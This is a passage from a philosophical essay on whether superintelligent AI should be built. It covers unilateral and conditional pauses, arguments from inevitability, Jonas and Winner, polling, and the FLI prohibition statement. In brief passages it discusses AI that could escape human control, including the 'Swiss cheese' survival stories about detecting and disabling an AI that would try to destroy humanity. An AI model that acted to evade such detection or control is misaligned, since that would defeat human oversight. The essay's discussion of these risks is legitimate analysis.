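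The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that much well-meant work on alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025), he says the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. An AI that reliably does what its users want would still give them that power. So even people who work only on safety may be speeding up the race, especially if they solve a problem that would otherwise have kept a product off the market.

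Carlsmith, the philosopher who criticized Alexander's idea of a Gardener, weighed these questions in November 2025, when he left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He says in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic than with it. He thinks the good things Anthropic is unusually likely to do outweigh its part in speeding up the race, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

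He also says this doesn't have to settle whether he should work there. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and thinks they are right to stay. This distinction is reasonable because a safety researcher, unlike Parfit's gunmen, can often reduce the harm an organization does, even without making it harmless.

Carlsmith acknowledges several drawbacks to joining Anthropic. The company already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, his pay could bias him, and outsiders might take his decision as a stronger endorsement of the company than he intends. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted to do. Setting a condition like this in advance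 is a useful safeguard for anyone in George's position, because people find it easier to keep a limit they set before they had colleagues and a salary to lose.

### Promising to stop if the others do

Someone who doesn't want to stop alone can offer to stop if others will, and many campaigners ask for this. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants major powers to say they are willing to halt, with enough of them willing that none would be at a disadvantage. It also quotes David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests. His plan is for company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then for the United States and China to do the same, and then for the pause to become international.

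A company that promises to stop if its rivals also stop loses almost nothing if they refuse. A company that says it builds only because others do ought therefore to publish the terms on which it would stop. If its rivals accept those terms and it carries on, everyone will know that competition was not the real reason. If it won't publish any terms, outsiders have good reason to doubt its excuse.

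A promise to stop if others stop is not enough to end a race. Two companies can both make this promise and keep racing for years without breaking it, because neither has stopped first. They could fix this by setting a date to stop together, but they would still have to decide which developers must take part. An agreement that requires every developer in the world to join may never take effect, while an agreement among only three would leave a fourth free to overtake them.

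Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks it can be easier for a company to go first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he argues that Alexander attacks only the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving defends a version in which one leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves affected staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. It invites others to join and to improve the definition over time. If nobody joins, it starts training again.

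Irving also disputes the idea that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep such a promise, executives must judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals have stopped, or would stop, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A pause that has already begun gives rivals something definite to respond to.

On the earlier figures, a temporary pause is easier to justify than leaving the race for good. The much more careful company faces a 22 per cent risk of disaster if it stays in the race. Assume that a global pause would cut this to 5 per cent and won't happen unless the company acts. If the company leaves for good and this delays the technology by only a month, leaving is justified only if it has at least about a 31 per cent chance of bringing about a global pause. If the company pauses for a few months and nobody follows, its chance of winning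 when it resumes is 30 per cent instead of 40, and the overall risk is 24 per cent. Such a pause is worth trying if the chance that others follow is above about 11 per cent.

A temporary pause can still fail, because rivals who know it will end soon may just wait, and the company's investors may not allow a second attempt. A pause also works only if the company is large enough for its rivals to care what it does. One employee who stops work for three months will hardly influence a competitor, but employees could adapt the contract that Ricón proposed for the fish farmers. Each could pledge to resign only once, say, a third of the company's researchers have signed the same pledge. Nobody would have to resign alone, and the company could not easily replace everyone who left.

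If too few people sign, each of them faces the choice George first faced. A conditional promise can show that someone would rather stop, but it doesn't settle whether they should keep building in the meantime. Someone who thinks the work is tolerable if it makes a disaster less likely can reasonably stay, provided they keep checking whether it does. Joseph Rotblat, for instance, left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had abandoned the bomb he had wanted to deter. But someone who believes nobody should be building the technology, as George believed about his weapons, has a reason to leave regardless of who would replace them.

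## Whether to build it as a question for philosophy

Someone deciding whether to resign from an AI company has to take most of what other people do as given. But governments and the leading companies largely determine, through their own decisions, whether anyone builds superintelligence. So when they say it is pointless to ask whether to build it, they seem to be making a mistake in reasoning, even if every earlier step of the inevitability argument is true.

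### Why a forecast can't make the decision

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. The inevitability argument does the same. Its first four steps are about who can build advanced AI, what they would gain and what they will do. A conclusion about what anyone should do also needs a premise about what is worth wanting. Of two people who accept the same forecast, one might add that it is best for democracies to have the technology first and conclude that they should build it, while the other might add that nobody should help to cause a catastrophe and conclude the opposite.

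Forecasts are still useful for making decisions. A town planning its flood defences needs to know how much rain to expect. The difficulty arises when the forecast covers the decision itself. In 1958 the philosophers Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that people can't be certain what they will do while they are still deciding. When the head of an AI company predicts AGI within a few years, the prediction depends partly on that company's plans, so it is circular to give the prediction as the reason for those plans.

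The circle matters more when there are fewer builders. One fish farmer among a thousand can treat the state of the lake as almost fixed. If Borretti is right that only two companies are at the frontier, each company that predicts what will happen there is largely predicting its own behaviour.

In a 1986 thought experiment by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a certain book. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, but he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter thought he should decline. Others reply that he should accept, because nothing prevents him from writing the review and laziness is no excuse.

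If Jackson and Pargetter are right, people should sometimes take forecasts of their own behaviour into account. But this doesn't particularly favour building AI. A company that plans to race ahead and stop just before the danger point would have to ask whether it would stop, and if it wouldn't, that is a reason not to race.

### Winner and Jonas

The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this way of thinking in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of why so many modern writers describe technology as out of control. He took their feeling seriously but did not conclude that machines have a will. One of his explanations was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have. For instance, a company that has spent a fortune on data centres may start looking for a goal ambitious enough to justify the expense.

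Winner ended with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. On his reading, Victor Frankenstein's great failure is that he runs away from his creature and takes no responsibility for what becomes of it. Winner thought modern societies do something similar when they launch large technical systems and then treat the consequences as fate. He suggested that people disconnect some technologies for a while to find out how much they depend on them and whether they want them back.

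In a 1980 paper quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, he also argued that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit soon make their choices hard to reverse. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money. It put an estimated 32,000 people out of work. When an organization representing farm workers sued, many people dismissed the critics as enemies of progress.

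The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt mainly with how people treat those around them, because nobody could do much to anyone else. Since modern technology lets people endanger all later human life, he proposed a new rule that they act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Jonas inferred that people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity. When forecasts conflict on something this important, he wanted people to give more weight to the pessimistic one.

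Jonas did allow risking everything to escape a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good. On this view, the hope of curing every disease could not justify a risk of extinction. But the exception could cover much of the AI race, because people who fear a permanent tyranny under a rival's superintelligence believe they are escaping a supreme evil. The rule also gives no clear answer if both building and not building could end in disaster. It is most useful against people who defend the risk only by citing its benefits.

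### If nobody can prevent it

The best reply to the choice objection is the principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can". A bystander who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Similarly, if no employee, company or government can stop superintelligence alone, none of them has a duty to stop it. Humanity as a whole could stop it, but humanity has no way of making decisions, so it is hard to see how it could have duties. The objector may still wish that nobody would build superintelligence, but apparently can't say that anyone does wrong by failing to prevent it.

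A company that can't prevent others from building superintelligence can still refrain from building it, so the principle behind this reply doesn't excuse the builders.

People also say "can't" when they mean "won't". The philosopher David Estlund argues that selfishness doesn't cancel a duty. A man who can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside still ought to stop. In the same way, governments that could sign and enforce a treaty but don't want to are unwilling rather than unable.

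When Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, he made one claim about what people can do and another about what they should want. Somebody who thinks a pause is undesirable has little reason to find out whether it is feasible. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects both claims in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, governments would find out whether an agreement is possible by trying to reach one.

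### A duty to organize

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. In one of her cases, passengers in a subway car watch one stranger attack another. They could easily stop him together, and what they should do is obvious, so Held thought they could be responsible as a group for doing nothing. In another case, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building, and he dies because they can't agree on how to free him. Held thought they might not be to blame for failing to use any particular method, but they could still be responsible for not forming a group that could choose one.

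Stephanie Collins argues that when people could solve a problem only by organizing, each of them can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. This fits the rule that "ought" implies "can", because an individual can take such steps even if only the group can solve the problem.

Governments that can't yet stop an AI race may therefore have a duty to develop the ability to do so. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability "capability restraint" and lists it with progress on safety and the ability to judge risks as three things that make AI development safer. The AI company staff who asked the US government in July to develop a means of slowing AI were asking for capability restraint.

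Held's answer is weaker for AI than for the subway car. Informed people disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence, so at most there is a duty to create a body that can decide, and that body might decide to build it. The passengers can restrain the attacker if enough of them help, even if one hides. But if a ban has to include every country able to build superintelligence, one country's firm refusal makes it impossible, and the others can't have a duty to achieve it. They might still have a duty to pressure that country, or to agree on a slowdown without it.

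The third problem is that people must also be able to organize before they can have a duty to do so. Holly Lawford-Smith argues that assigning obligations to uncoordinated groups is a mistake and doesn't help individuals decide what to do. Her objection is serious for a group of eight billion people, but less so for two governments and a handful of companies that already meet with each other.

### The case for building

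If people can choose whether to build a technology, they still have to decide whether they should. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think full automation is both certain and good, because they expect it to make people rich and speed up medicine. Amodei also makes the medical argument. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

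About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With a little over eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more of them than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A 25-year halt would have to lower it by about nine points. People who also care about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction.

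That calculation attributes all the cures to superintelligence. If people could get most of them from less dangerous AI, far fewer would die because of the wait. Much of the disagreement between the two sides therefore depends on whether medical research needs a general, autonomous intelligence or only very good tools.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, makes a different case for continuing. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction, and inverts the slogan of those who want a ban: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". On this account, only two forces drive AI forward. One is the steady improvement of computer chips, and the other is a huge rise in investment, which depends on the mood of the markets. A pause would probably scare investors away and cause an AI winter,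 a long period with little money or progress, and it would be difficult to start again.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the worry that if people don't build superintelligence now, they may never build it. Grace compares this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If superintelligence is so valuable, Grace argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also thinks it strange to trust the present generation to make this choice so much more than later ones.

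Grace has the better argument about whether a pause could forfeit AI permanently. Even after investors left, chips would keep improving. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same computing power would cost about a thousandth as much after 20 years, and a much smaller investment would be enough to start again. A government might keep a ban in force long after it stopped being useful, as American regulators did with the strep A vaccine trials, but even that ban ended after about thirty years. wolajacy's fear is also hard to reconcile with Mechanize's forecast that AI is inevitable, since a pause can't permanently prevent something inevitable.

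### The case against building

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI would absorb the power of the companies and states racing to build it, though they expect it to give them power. He defines AGI as a system that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Such a system could replace people entirely. Its superhuman successors would be a second intelligent species, and he doesn't see how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

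Aguirre thinks many of the dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what its users wanted. A few companies could take over most economic activity, terrorists could get help with weapons, and rival states could go to war to stop each other from getting ahead. He prefers what he calls Tool AI, which may be extremely capable but never combines all three properties at that level. He expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education. To keep developers within these limits, he proposes counting and capping the computing power used for AI, and making companies strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous systems.

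The weak point is the boundary between a tool and an AGI. Customers want AI to work for longer without supervision and on a wider range of tasks, so a company could approach AGI through a series of improvements that each look harmless. Caps on computing power would help, but less and less over time. Aguirre also accepts that humanity might one day choose to build superintelligence, once people understand it well enough and can govern it.

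The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the question from the other end in *AI Survival Stories*. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years, and find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from making AI extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
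- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would try to.

They compare these four protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Disaster happens only if all four fail. If each had an even chance of failing when the others failed, the risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If one of the four, a ban, were impossible, the risk would double to 12.5 per cent. Even a ban with a one in ten chance of success removes a tenth of the danger that would otherwise remain. A ban is therefore worth working for even if it will probably fail, as long as the attempt doesn't damage the other three protections.

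Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see the race as the main obstacle to a ban, because no single player can stop it and everybody wants the benefits of advanced AI. If the models of the race are right, this is the weakest part of their discussion, since a state that fears disaster enough can do better by stopping when its rival stops. They suggest being ready to use AI accidents as occasions to ban more powerful systems. But Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (*Time*), wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

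### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which takes a position between building superintelligence and refusing for ever to build it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories, who otherwise had little in common, included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

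The second condition makes the Statement more than a demand for safety. If every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want to live with it, the prohibition would continue. The first condition has a practical problem, because scientists may struggle to agree about a system that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker systems and develop theories of control, but a strict sceptic could always say this wasn't enough. A prohibition on these terms might last much longer than some of the Statement's signatories expect.

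Polls suggest that most Americans would support something like it. In the Institute's own 2025 poll, 64 per cent wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build superhuman AI, and only about 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in 2026 that would pause AI and ban superintelligence, and *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a large majority supports it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

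CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a milder result from September 2026, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The findings are compatible, because a person can want slower progress on AI in general and no superintelligence at all. They also suggest how much wording matters, since "AI" may bring to mind a useful chatbot and "superintelligence" a machine beyond anyone's control. The Future of Life Institute is campaigning for a prohibition, so agreement between several polls is stronger evidence than the institute's figure alone. No poll measures what people would give up for a ban, such as a cure for a relative's illness.

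### Who is entitled to decide

A few companies now decide whether to develop superintelligence, and governments mostly let them. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which leaves out whether to build it. Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately rather than let a race determine it.

Aguirre's position follows from the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A superintelligence could affect everybody on Earth, so on this principle even a vote of the whole American public, about 4 per cent of the world's population, would be too narrow. People in poor countries have a special claim to be heard, because AI companies often cite them as the people who will benefit most. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a study of two essays by AI chief executives, Barkett (2026) objects that the essays present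 these people as beneficiaries but give them no part in deciding what the future should be.

One objection is that nobody held a vote on electricity or the internet, and most people are glad to have both. Societies usually let inventors go ahead and deal with the problems afterwards, which is a good policy when they can correct their mistakes. But it is a bad policy for a technology that could kill everyone or leave people permanently unable to change course, because they might not get a chance to correct anything.

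It is also unclear what procedure would count as humanity deciding. If every country had a veto, one government could deny medical cures to the rest of the world, but a bare majority could impose a risk of death on billions of people who had refused it. A treaty among the main powers is more realistic, though some of those governments don't answer to their own people. Ordinary people agree more than these difficulties suggest, at least in the United States. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America have all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

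Until there is a fair procedure, one advantage of waiting is that the next generation would still be free to build superintelligence, whereas building it now may leave them no choice. The strength of this argument depends on Grace's view that people could start again. Waiting also does harm that no later decision can repair, because people will die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence could have cured.

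### Whether talk of inevitability is self-fulfilling

Some critics think the public has hardly discussed whether to build superintelligence because influential people keep talking as though the matter were settled. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay on Substack, argues that many people see technical progress as inevitable and good, so questioning AGI can feel like opposing progress. Two studies from 2026 closely examined talk that treats the matter as settled.

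Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings* covers about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of about three lines into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because their technology carries American values. Leach notes that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The witnesses could answer that AI will advance somewhere in the world regardless, while America could easily lose its lead.

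The study is limited because Leach did the coding alone and doesn't report how often each theme came up. The paper puts the number of witnesses at 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from industry were either about half or nearly two-thirds of the total. The study also can't show that senators got their beliefs from the companies. Senator Cory Booker said in the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, but the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image didn't testify until the third.

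Barkett closely read two essays from autumn 2024 to compare how they present the future: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett found four habits in both. The writers make prophecies after distancing themselves from prophecy, present AGI as the next stage of history, mention risks without letting them change the conclusion, and imply that their own companies are indispensable. Altman, for example, reduces decades of competing research and investment to "deep learning worked", as if nobody had made a choice.

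Some of the evidence for inevitability is thinner than Barkett suggests. Altman writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold their will. Amodei comes closest to the word "inevitably" in a passage about humanity's progress towards democracy and the rule of law, and he immediately softens it to a tendency. Barkett also acknowledges that a study of two texts can't show how readers reacted to them.

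Neither study shows that talk of inevitability helps to bring AI about, but researchers have proposed a plausible way that it could. Barkett draws on an argument from sociology that promises about a technology attract money and talented people, who make the promises more likely to come true. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. They argued that this creates a "lock-in", because investors expect returns and officials have to keep their promises.

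Game theory suggests that talk of inevitability can cause an avoidable race if the rivals are in an assurance game, such as the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a hunter should cooperate only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to, so someone who persuades each hunter that the other will chase hares can make both do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, hearing that the race is inevitable changes nothing, because a player races whatever they expect the other to do.

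Researchers could test this by telling one randomly chosen group of legislators or officials that AI is inevitable, telling another that countries have held back dangerous technologies before, and comparing the groups' support for a treaty. American voters have heard for years that nobody can stop AI, but polls suggest that most of them still want someone to try. It may matter more whether politicians believe that AI can't be stopped. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee that could have proposed a pause, said of the idea, "I don't think it's going to happen."
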